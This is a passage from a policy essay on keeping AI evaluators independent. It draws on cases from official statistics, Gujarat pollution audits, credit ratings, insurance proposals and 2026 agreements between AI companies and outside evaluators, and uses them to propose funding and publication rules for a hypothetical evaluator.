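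Prosecutors nevertheless accused him of inflating the deficit, which some Greek politicians blamed for deeper austerity. Judges cleared him of this for the third time in 2019. But in 2017 a court had found him guilty of breach of duty because he did not let ELSTAT's board vote on the corrected figures before he sent them, according to Amstat News' *Georgiou Requests Reopening of ‘Violation of Duty’ Case* (2023). He received a two-year suspended sentence. Also in 2017, another court convicted him of "simple slander", which Amstat News explains as making true statements that damage someone's reputation.

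In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair trial on the breach-of-duty charge. Two months later Greece's Supreme Court annulled the slander ruling. The American Statistical Association (2025) welcomed the Supreme Court's decision to reopen the breach-of-duty case, and argued that Georgiou had followed the European code when he refused to hold a vote. The Supreme Court annulled that conviction in 2026, after what Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) called 15 years of persecution.

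The idea behind the breach-of-duty charge has some merit, because a board can catch a mistake that one person misses, and a statistics chief with sole responsibility could be incompetent or biased. A board can provide that check by approving the methods before anyone knows the result. If it votes afterwards, members who dislike the number can block it without finding an error. Wexcombe's commission should likewise approve testing methods in advance and have no vote on whether the model broke in seven times.

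Georgiou had left ELSTAT in 2015, two years before the convictions, so a fixed term and for-cause protection could no longer have helped him. Other statisticians could see what had happened to him after an honest correction, and that might influence them even if no minister ever contacted them.

Wexcombe's statute should therefore give its director and testers lifelong protection from prosecution and lawsuits over findings they made in good faith. It should also require the state to pay for their defence. Otherwise, Orrin could sue a former director over lost sales when she no longer had government lawyers to defend her.

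A good-faith rule alone would not have protected Georgiou, because his accusers claimed that he had inflated the deficit deliberately. The statute could also bar cases over any finding that a second qualified body has checked and accepted, as Eurostat did with Georgiou's figures, though bribery should always remain a crime.

### The US Bureau of Labor Statistics after August 2025

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and sharply reduced its figures for the two previous months. President Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and claimed, without offering evidence, that the numbers were rigged. Revisions are routine, but they require an office to publicly replace its own earlier figures, and opponents can cite those changes against it.

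Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticised the bureau, to replace her, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. A career official led the bureau until the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a bureau economist, by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026, as Mutikani (2026) reported in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*. Hours earlier, the bureau had published its largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal.

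The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has continued to publish bad news. On 4 December 2026 it reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and it lowered its figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs (PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026)). No evidence has emerged that anyone manipulated the data.

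One probable reason is that the commissioner is the bureau's only political appointee, so a false total would have to get past career staff. In Argentina the government had removed the people who compiled the index. Matsumoto promised senators that career staff would approve any change in method and that the bureau would announce it beforehand, with the supporting research. But the administration is removing job protections from about 50,000 federal employees whose work it considers relevant to policy. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, told Mutikani that she feared statisticians would be among them.

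The bureau has suffered more visibly from a lack of staff and money. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. It has reduced the sample for its consumer price index and dropped about 350 producer price indexes. It could not survey households during a 43-day government shutdown in 2025, so it never published an unemployment rate for October, the first such gap in its history. Governments of both parties had underfunded the bureau for years, so not all of this is punishment for unwelcome figures. *Statistical agency staffing cuts put federal data under new scrutiny* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the senior Democrat on the responsible House committee pressed for a hearing on the losses.

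Trust fell even though the figures do not seem to have been manipulated. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 American adults, 15% had a high degree of trust in federal information about jobs and unemployment, down from 25% in 2024. Trust in federal information about health care and abortion, which McEntarfer did not oversee, also fell by ten points, so her dismissal may not explain the decline.

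Party loyalty explains more. AP-NORC found that the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies fell from 72% to 41%, while the share among Republicans rose from 26% to 49%. Many people apparently judge official figures by who is president, much as people in the earlier experiment judged the spraying of citrus trees by the president linked to it.

In *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026) estimated that the dismissal cost the American economy roughly $20 billion in output. They based this on the rise in an index that counts newspaper articles about uncertain economic policy, comparing the week before 1 August with the week after. They also estimated that trust in official statistics brings about $25 of benefit for every dollar of the bureau's budget.

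The researchers acknowledge that these figures are rough estimates. Trump also announced new tariffs that week, and the weak jobs report would have worried businesses in any case. Groshen is not a neutral judge of what her former agency is worth. But the bureau costs only about $700 million a year, so the conclusion that trust in its figures is worth more than its budget would hold even if the estimates were far too high.

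Trump wanted better figures, so readers now have more reason to doubt the bureau's good news, but not its bad news.

### Translating the rules for an AI evaluator

An AI evaluator can protect its methods by registering a test plan before testing starts. Wexcombe would specify which version of Orrin's model it will test, how many trials it will run, how long each will last, which tools the model will have and what counts as a break-in. It would then publish the result of every trial.

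Without a plan, Wexcombe could get a convenient answer by repeating the test. Suppose Orrin's model breaks in 35% of the time. A batch of twenty trials has about a 12% chance of producing four or fewer break-ins, an apparent rate of 20% at most. If Wexcombe could run five batches and publish only the lowest result, that chance would rise to about 47%.

Publishing the plan in advance would create a different problem, because Orrin could train its model to do well on those tests. That would be like giving Argentina's government the list of shops. Wexcombe can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that is computed from the plan and changes if anyone alters a word. When Wexcombe releases the plan with its report, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the plan hasn't changed.

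A plan shouldn't stop testers from following up on surprises. If the model unexpectedly tries to trick a hospital employee into revealing a password, the testers should investigate, and the report should say that the follow-up test was not in the plan.

The plan should also fix the publication date. AI evaluators can't announce dates a year ahead, as statistics offices do, because companies decide when to launch their models. But Wexcombe can set a date once Orrin hands over its model. The model mandate requires publication seven days after the report goes to the minister, and a nervous director could avoid publishing by not sending it. If no report appears on the set date, Wexcombe should have to publish an explanation that day. Outsiders noticed the missing American unemployment rate at once because they knew when to expect it. If CAISSI had had a publication calendar, they would have noticed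 just as quickly when it stopped publishing.

Seven days is also much longer than the 24 hours British officials used to have. The minister needs some of that time to decide whether to permit the release, and Britain kept a similar exception. Orrin needs time to point out errors and repair flaws. Neither needs to show the draft to press officers or investors, and if Orrin's shares trade publicly, anyone who sees the draft could profit by trading on it.

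Wexcombe should therefore publish a log of everyone outside the organisation who saw the draft, and what they asked for. Britain's justice ministry has published something less detailed, a *Statement of compliance with the Pre-Release Access to Official Statistics Order 2008* (2016), which describes how its ministers and officials get figures early. In the hard case described earlier, with one request from Orrin added, the log might look like this:

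| Day | Who had the draft | What they asked for | What Wexcombe did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The minister and two officials | A note that the test network lacked the monitoring most hospitals have | Added it |
| 2 | Orrin's head of security | Removal of the name of a flaw that hospitals have not yet repaired | Removed it for 30 days |
| 3 | The minister | The word "manageable" | Refused |
| 4 | The minister | A new test with Orrin's latest safeguards | Agreed, and kept the existing result in the report |

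Officials who know about the log may telephone instead, so staff should record calls too. Staff could still miss a remark at a dinner, but a minister would have to think about how her request for "manageable" would look in print.

Wexcombe should publish its corrections as prominently as its findings. For example, it might discover that an administrator's password had been left in an open file during two of the seven successful break-ins. Without those two trials, the result is five in eighteen, or 28%, still well above the minister's level of 10%. The correction should give both numbers and state that the conclusion stands. Wexcombe could also schedule a second test three months later, because testers often learn how to get more out of a model. Announcing this test in the original report would make readers less likely to see a higher figure as an admission of error or evidence of a plot,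 although scheduled revisions did not prevent McEntarfer's dismissal.

Finally, the report should appear on Wexcombe's own website without a minister's foreword. She can publish her comments elsewhere, after the report is out.

### Dangerous findings and changing models

Statistics offices protect the people who answer their surveys by publishing totals and keeping individual answers secret. Wexcombe can often do something similar. For example, it can report that the model broke in during seven of twenty trials without explaining how.

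Sometimes even the overall result is dangerous to publish. If Wexcombe announces that a model already on sale can help a novice make a pathogen, it tells would-be attackers which model to use. It may therefore have to delay the announcement until Orrin has repaired or withdrawn the model. To outsiders, that delay would look the same as a ministry suppressing an embarrassing report.

Wexcombe can reduce the suspicion by publishing a notice on the planned date, stating that it is withholding a finding, who made that decision, and the latest date on which the finding will appear. The notice could include a hash of the full report so that nobody can quietly soften the text in the meantime. A second evaluator with security clearance could read the full version and confirm that the danger is real. But unlike a statistics office announcing a delay, Wexcombe could help someone commit mass murder,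 because attackers would guess from the notice that the model is worth trying.

The other difficulty is that Orrin might update its model every few weeks. If another evaluator repeats Wexcombe's test a month later and gets two break-ins in twenty, Wexcombe may have made a mistake, or Orrin may have improved the model. To find out which, the second evaluator needs the version Wexcombe tested, so the law should require Orrin to keep a copy and make it available.

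The tests also go out of date. Once almost every new model can break into Wexcombe's practice hospital, the test no longer separates the more dangerous models from the rest. When statistics offices change a method, they can calculate both the old and new series for a while, so that users can see how much of a jump comes from the method. Wexcombe could run its old and new tests on the same model, but that would nearly double the work when it may have only days.

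The protection that worked in Argentina, checking by outsiders, is the hardest to reproduce. Anyone with an internet connection could see the supermarkets' prices, but outsiders can test Orrin's model before it goes on sale only if Orrin lets them. After the launch, they can buy access and repeat Wexcombe's published tests, unless Orrin closes their accounts. They would be more convincing if they first matched other evaluators' results on uncontroversial models, as Cavallo did with prices in Chile. But by the time they test Orrin's model, the hospital manager may already have installed it, relying on a false clean report.

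## Deciding who chooses and pays the evaluator

A registered test plan and a fixed publication date do little for Wexcombe if it can't pay its testers next year. Whoever funds it can threaten to stop. Choosing which evaluator gets the work is a separate power. The law can give these powers to different parties, though people tend to treat them as one because a company that hires its own evaluator has both.

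Kalkar and colleagues point to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can order an outside review of a bank and choose the reviewer, while the bank pays. METR, by contrast, has refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. A developer that disliked METR's last report could invite a different evaluator next time.

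### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies can no longer choose or pay their evaluators comes from pollution audits of factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit yearly audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to compare the usual arrangement with a new one (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

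Under the usual arrangement, each plant chose and paid a private audit firm. The rules included some reasonable safeguards: audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

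The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for the new arrangement, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
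4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers also sent the re-check teams to plants under the old arrangement. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

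Under the new arrangement, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants risked the most from an accurate reading. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflate the 0.21 estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped.

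These figures give a rough idea of how much the new arrangement added to credibility. Under the old arrangement, about 44% of all readings were actually over the limit, compared with about 34% of those reported as passing. Under the new one, the shares were about 38% and about 8%. These estimates assume that auditors never reported a plant as over the limit when it was within it.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new arrangement got all of them. There is some weaker evidence on two of them, accuracy pay and re-checks. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations, after allowing for existing trends, so the pay probably had an effect of its own. Audit firms also reported more accurately on plants under the old arrangement if a re-check team had recently visited one of their clients. There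 is no comparable evidence to separate the effect of random assignment from that of payment through the fund.

Several audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one. The new arrangement therefore didn't work just by attracting better auditors, and higher income alone can't explain the change.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks. An auditor nobody can dismiss will still skip measurements if the fee doesn't cover them. Anyone who copies only the central fund is relying on an arrangement the experiment didn't test.

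Re-checking is easier for AI than for factories in one respect, because a saved copy of Orrin's model doesn't change between visits, while a factory's smoke does. But pollution auditors all measured the same things by the same procedures, while two honest AI evaluators may differ in how well they get a model to perform. The Gujarat regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity or water, and had done so to about 10% of the plants in the year before the study. A developer that faces no penalty has less reason to fix what an honest evaluator finds.

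### Bond ratings and forensic experts

Two other studies help separate the effects of payment from those of choice. Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging borrowers for ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same 800 or so corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978.

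While S&P charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Once it charged borrowers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. A general improvement in borrowers' finances is unlikely to explain the rise, because the comparison is between the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. The rise came among bonds that promised larger fees or were of lower quality, where S&P had the most reason to be generous. This suggests that the cause was a conflict of interest rather than S&P learning more about borrowers once they were its customers.

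Duflo and colleagues cite a similar comparison by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, who found that a rating agency paid by borrowers gave higher ratings than one paid by investors, especially when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. For an AI evaluator, the share of income that comes from one developer may therefore matter more than whether it takes any company money.

The 2008 financial crisis showed that letting banks choose their rating agency gave the agencies an added reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency would go to another that gave it. An agency therefore had reason to be lenient even if no bank had ever complained to it.

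Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists assess how dangerous an offender is, usually for one side in a court case. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 of them to score the same offenders' files. The researchers told some that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. The difference was larger on the scale that left more to the expert's judgement.

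The researchers paid the experts whichever side the experts thought they were working for, so a flat fee from a neutral source doesn't guarantee a neutral finding. Some experts may have hoped for more work from the same side, but others may have just wanted to help it. Loyalties are probably stronger in a court case than in a model test, because a court case has two declared opponents. Even so, an evaluator's contract should make clear that its client is the fund or the public. Counting break-ins also leaves less room for loyalty to affect the result than scoring a model's "cyber risk" from one to ten.

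### What each source of money leaves exposed

| Source of money | Who chooses the evaluator | Main pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly government budget | The government | A cut after an unwelcome report |
| Multi-year settlement | The government | A cut when the settlement ends |
| User fees set by law | The law | Industry bargaining over fees and deadlines |
| The company as client | The company | Loss of the next contract |
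| Philanthropy | The donor picks whom to support, and the developer whom to admit | The donor's opinions and investments |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Influence over the fund's managers |
| Insurers | The insurer | Neglect of harms too large for insurers to pay |

A yearly budget lets a ministry punish an evaluator without editing its reports or dismissing its staff. The ministry can always give another reason for a cut, and few people will notice when the sum is as small as CAISSI's $10 million. If Parliament instead voted Wexcombe's money for five years at a time, ministers couldn't respond to each report by changing its budget. Wexcombe would still have a reason to be agreeable in the fifth year, but Parliament could weaken that reason by voting the next five years' money in the third year. Parliament should also let the sum rise with the cost of testing, because a fixed budget may buy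 far fewer tests of a model that needs more computing power.

Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts, through a private version of a multi-year settlement. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta paid an initial $130 million over six years into a trust it cannot revoke. Meta therefore can't take the money back after a decision it dislikes. But the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust, so the company could let it run out.

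Drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines since 1992. No single company gains much leverage by paying, because it can't take its drug to a rival regulator and owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The industry as a whole has more leverage, because Congress renews the fees every five years after the FDA and the industry negotiate them, and the FDA accepts target deadlines for its reviews in return for the money. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before these deadlines had more safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data. An AI developer would probably care even more about speed than a drug company does. AI evaluators should therefore accept fees without promising to finish within a set number of days, or at least keep the right to publish an "unfinished" result.

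Under the company-as-client model, the company both chooses and pays its evaluator, and other business between them can further weaken the evaluator's independence. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. The paper suggests making companies change evaluators after a set period. That may help prevent evaluators from becoming too friendly with their clients, but Gujarat already had a three-year limit when 29% of readings were false. A plant that has to change auditors can still choose another lenient one.

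A developer that must hire its own evaluator can at least give up some of its leverage in advance. It could sign a three-year contract that it can't cancel because of a finding, pay each year's fee before testing starts, and publish the amount. An independent committee of its board, rather than the managers who want to release the model, could choose the evaluator.

An evaluator funded by philanthropy doesn't depend on the developer for money, but it still depends on the developer for access. It also depends on its donors, and the study of system cards found that there are few of them. A donor who is convinced that AI is dangerous might not renew a grant to an evaluator that keeps finding models harmless, while a donor who owns shares in a developer might prefer those findings. Readers can account for these interests only if the evaluator names its donors and says how much each gives.

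### How a pooled fund would work

A pooled fund takes money from all developers and decides which evaluator tests which model. Koivula and Tlaie proposed a voluntary one in 2025. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated at roughly $10 million to $50 million. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, would bring the first members together, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund. Companies could set up the fund without waiting for a law, but a member that disliked a report could leave.

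Kalkar and colleagues (November 2026) want a law that forces companies to pay. Their design works as follows:

1. A public oversight body decides which private evaluators are qualified to be IVOs.
2. A fund administrator, housed in that body but separately governed, collects fees in advance. Neither companies nor IVOs have a role in governing it. A publicly accountable body approves the fees and budget, and outside accountants audit the fund each year.
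3. Each company's fee depends on the expected work, such as how many model families it has and how complex they are to assess. Smaller firms pay less.
4. The administrator divides the money among five accounts: the assessments themselves; a protected reserve for repeats, incidents and disputes; grants for better methods and new evaluators; public reporting; and administration.
5. IVOs bid for each job by submitting a test plan. A committee whose members serve fixed terms first checks whether the plan, the staff and the security are good enough, and compares prices only among the bids that pass. If several qualify, it can rotate the work.
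6. The company can object to an IVO that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but can't pick a replacement.
7. The administrator pays in stages, for example when the IVO has collected the data and when it delivers its final report. Payment depends on competent staff having followed the plan. An IVO earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.
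8. The oversight body reviews the quality of past work. Good reviews help an IVO win later jobs, and serious lapses can cost it its status.

The protected reserve may be the most useful detail. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto spending from it, so nobody can block a second test by saying there is no money.

The design resembles the Gujarat arrangement but replaces random assignment with bidding. Bidding makes sense when evaluators differ in skill, but it gives the committee some discretion that others could try to influence. The design also omits accuracy pay. The ban on paying more for failures wouldn't rule it out, since Gujarat's bonus rewarded agreement with the re-checks regardless of what the readings showed. AI evaluators might earn such a bonus by guessing what a second evaluator would say, but this would be hard if the two teams worked separately and neither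 saw the other's results.

One objection is that the pressure on evaluators would move to the fund. A developer that could help choose the committee's members would no longer need to court Wexcombe's rivals one by one. Ministers could also interfere, because the fund sits inside a public body, and in the United States the president might be able to dismiss that body's head. Still, one committee that publishes its rules and awards is easier to watch than dozens of private contracts. Taking money from several sources can also help if reviewers are independent of the funders. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Separate committees oversee and review its research, independently of the sponsors and of each other.

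A more immediate problem is that there may be too few evaluators. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the experiment needed, but Kalkar and colleagues concede that the supply of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff. If only two IVOs can test a model for dangerous biology and one has a conflict of interest, the committee must appoint the other. Bidding also takes time, and Orrin is ten days from release. The fund could avoid this delay by assigning IVOs to developers a year ahead and settling only the test plan when a model is ready.

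Most of the bodies in the design don't exist yet, so a country that adopted it tomorrow would need another arrangement for the models that companies release while it hires staff for those bodies.

### What a levy might cost

Suppose a law covers ten developers, including Orrin, and together they release 24 models a year that need an assessment. A proper assessment costs $1 million, and a second evaluator repeats one in four, chosen at random. All the numbers here are invented.

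| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 24 assessments at $1 million each | $24 million |
| 6 repeats at $1 million each | $6 million |
| Reserve for disputes and incidents | $3 million |
| Methods, public reporting and administration | $7 million |
| **Total** | **$40 million** |

An equal split would cost each developer $4 million. With a sliding scale, the four largest could pay $7 million each and the other six, including Orrin, $2 million each. For a company that invests $50 billion a year, $7 million is 0.014% of that investment, less than a third of the rate Koivula and Tlaie suggested.

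Orrin releases one model a year, so it would pay twice what it would spend on hiring an evaluator itself. Much of the extra money would go to repeat tests. If an evaluator falsified three of the 24 reports, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one of them was among the six repeated. But a single mismatch wouldn't prove fraud, because honest tests of the same model also differ by chance. The fund should therefore look for evaluators whose results are repeatedly lower than the second team's, as the Gujarat researchers did by averaging many readings.

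How the fund charges companies also affects their behaviour. A fee of $1.7 million per model would raise the same total, but Orrin could avoid it by calling its next model a minor update. A fee based on a company's size can't be avoided that way, but it makes the fund depend more on the largest companies. If one of them refused to pay its $7 million, the fund could afford seven fewer assessments. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want payment in advance and legal action against companies that don't pay.

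The fund could also fail by paying evaluators too little. If it paid $600,000 for an assessment that costs $1 million, it would cover about the same fraction of the cost as Gujarat's plants did under the old arrangement, and evaluators would have the same reason to skip tests.

### Liability insurance instead

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, agrees that developers shouldn't choose their evaluators but doubts that governments can police the evaluators. He argues that private evaluators are used because government lacks technical expertise, and that a public body would need much the same expertise to second-guess their judgements. He would require developers to carry liability insurance.

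Under his proposal, an insurer promises to pay for harm that Orrin's model causes to others. Before setting a price, the insurer has its own specialists or an outside firm assess the model. It loses money on claims if it underestimates the risk, and loses Orrin to a competitor if it overestimates it. The insurer can also require fixes as a condition of cover. The government only sets the minimum cover and checks that the insurer can pay, so it doesn't need to know which models are safe.

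Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that certifies electrical goods. It began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who lost money when faulty wiring burned buildings down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and he thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are the ones it might burn. A hospital that Orrin's model breaks into may never have bought anything from Orrin, so customers put less pressure on Orrin to be safe. Cristian Trout makes a related point in a post for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Fireproofing a house also protects the neighbours, so the homeowner gains only part of the benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole street gains most of it.

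Weil acknowledges that insurance has a serious gap. Suppose Orrin's insurer has to pay at most $10 billion. A 1% chance of a $1 billion loss costs the insurer $10 million on average, and it will want that much in the premium. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe costs society $100 million on average, but costs the insurer only $1 million because its payout is capped. The insurer would therefore have ten times as much reason to prevent the smaller loss, even though the catastrophe's average cost to society is ten times as high. Weil wants continued public oversight of such risks, and suggests that all developers could share the cost when one of them causes a catastrophe. He also expects that the precautions insurers demand against ordinary losses, such as tighter containment, would make catastrophes less likely. That is plausible for break-ins, but less so for a model that tells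 a novice how to make a pathogen.

It is also unclear whether insurers want the job. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, said the technology was too much of a "black box". Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors without any record of losses. He adds that they can charge more when a model is hard to assess, which would give developers a reason to be open. But if no insurer offered enough cover, his rule would amount to a ban unless the government provided the insurance.

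Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking, is one of Weil's examples of a new risk that insurers learned to price. But *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security well enough to make them improve it. With AI, insurers often can't see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Insurers in that position need a credible evaluator as much as the hospital manager does.

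*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani and two co-authors, 2026) proposes that AI companies jointly own an insurer that would enforce standards, and that they review each other's incidents. Members would have the knowledge to judge one another, and a reason to be strict because they would pay for one another's mistakes. But they may also share an interest in keeping standards low and bad news private.

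Ordinary insurers may also keep their findings private. An insurer that learns of a flaw in Orrin's model can raise the premium without telling anyone, and may prefer to keep quiet if victims' lawyers could use the finding in court. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. Without that rule, insurance could make Orrin more careful without giving the hospital manager any assessment to read.

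The two proposals can work together. A pooled fund could pay for published tests of every model, including tests for catastrophes that insurers have little reason to price, and insurers could use the results to set premiums. A government that can't do both at once should probably start with the fund, because insurers would need good evaluators anyway.

### What evaluators and companies do now

Evaluators that refuse company fees often accept free use of the company's model, as METR has done. This is partly unavoidable, since nobody can test a model without running it, but the donated computing can be worth a lot. If an evaluator receives $5 million a year in grants and $3 million worth of computing from developers, its accounts may show no company income even though companies supply three-eighths of its resources. Free computing that the evaluator can use only to test the donor's model is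 closer to access than to payment. Credits that it can also use for its own research are a gift, which it would miss if an offended developer withdrew them. An evaluator should publish the value of both, and pay the normal price for any credits it can use for its own research.

Funding damages an evaluator's credibility more when it is undisclosed. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the work. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known of its role. Epoch said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and admitted that it should have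 insisted on more openness.

OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems, and nobody has shown that it did. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported in December 2024. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, so the gap isn't evidence of cheating. But readers in December had no way to judge the 25% score, because the company with the most to gain had paid for the test, seen the questions and reported the result. If Epoch had disclosed the funding in November, readers could at least have waited for an outside result.

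Under the largest new source of work for evaluators, the developer both chooses and pays the evaluator. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord calls for four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent board members that receives the reports. The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves".

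Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed in December to hire their external auditors by the end of the month. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Minimum internal standards for the safety controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so a company can sign a contract with its auditor before deciding what the auditor will measure it against.

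Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she would gain from rules that favour accredited firms like hers, but her description of the gap is accurate. A company could keep its promise by hiring a specialist to attack its models for months, or by asking a firm that helped design its controls to review a few documents.

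An outside auditor is still better than none, and the board committee could be useful. If its members choose the auditor and publish the fee, scope and length of the contract, the company's managers will find it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. If a manager in a hurry to release a model chooses instead, the arrangement will be close to the one in Gujarat before the experiment, but with no regulator able to cut off the company's electricity.

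## Agreeing terms with AI companies: access, redactions and staff ties

Suppose a pooled fund pays Wexcombe and assigns it to evaluate Orrin, so Orrin can neither choose its evaluator nor withhold the fee. Wexcombe still needs Orrin to provide the model, answer questions and show its records. If Orrin can stop doing this whenever it likes, it can still pressure Wexcombe. Losing access may even be worse for Wexcombe than losing a client, because it can look for other clients but can't get Orrin's model from anyone else.

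METR takes no fees from AI companies but still depends on them for access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR acknowledged in a November report on Anthropic that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so losing access to one company wouldn't end its work, but the others would see how it had treated that company. Without a law requiring developers to give them access, evaluators have only the terms they can negotiate. Such a law would remove much of the companies' leverage.

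### The 2026 agreements

Those terms changed quickly during 2026. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post on the results that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Readers knew OpenAI had approved it, but not whether the company had changed anything.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both were promising to host embedded evaluators, outside organisations whose staff work inside the company with access to its internal systems. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). On 16 November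 OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Сизов (2026) reports Anthropic's terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Transluce sets out its own terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research's terms.

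| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six researchers, ongoing | Six weeks from early December | Six researchers for four months |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected safety tests, transcripts and safety documents | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
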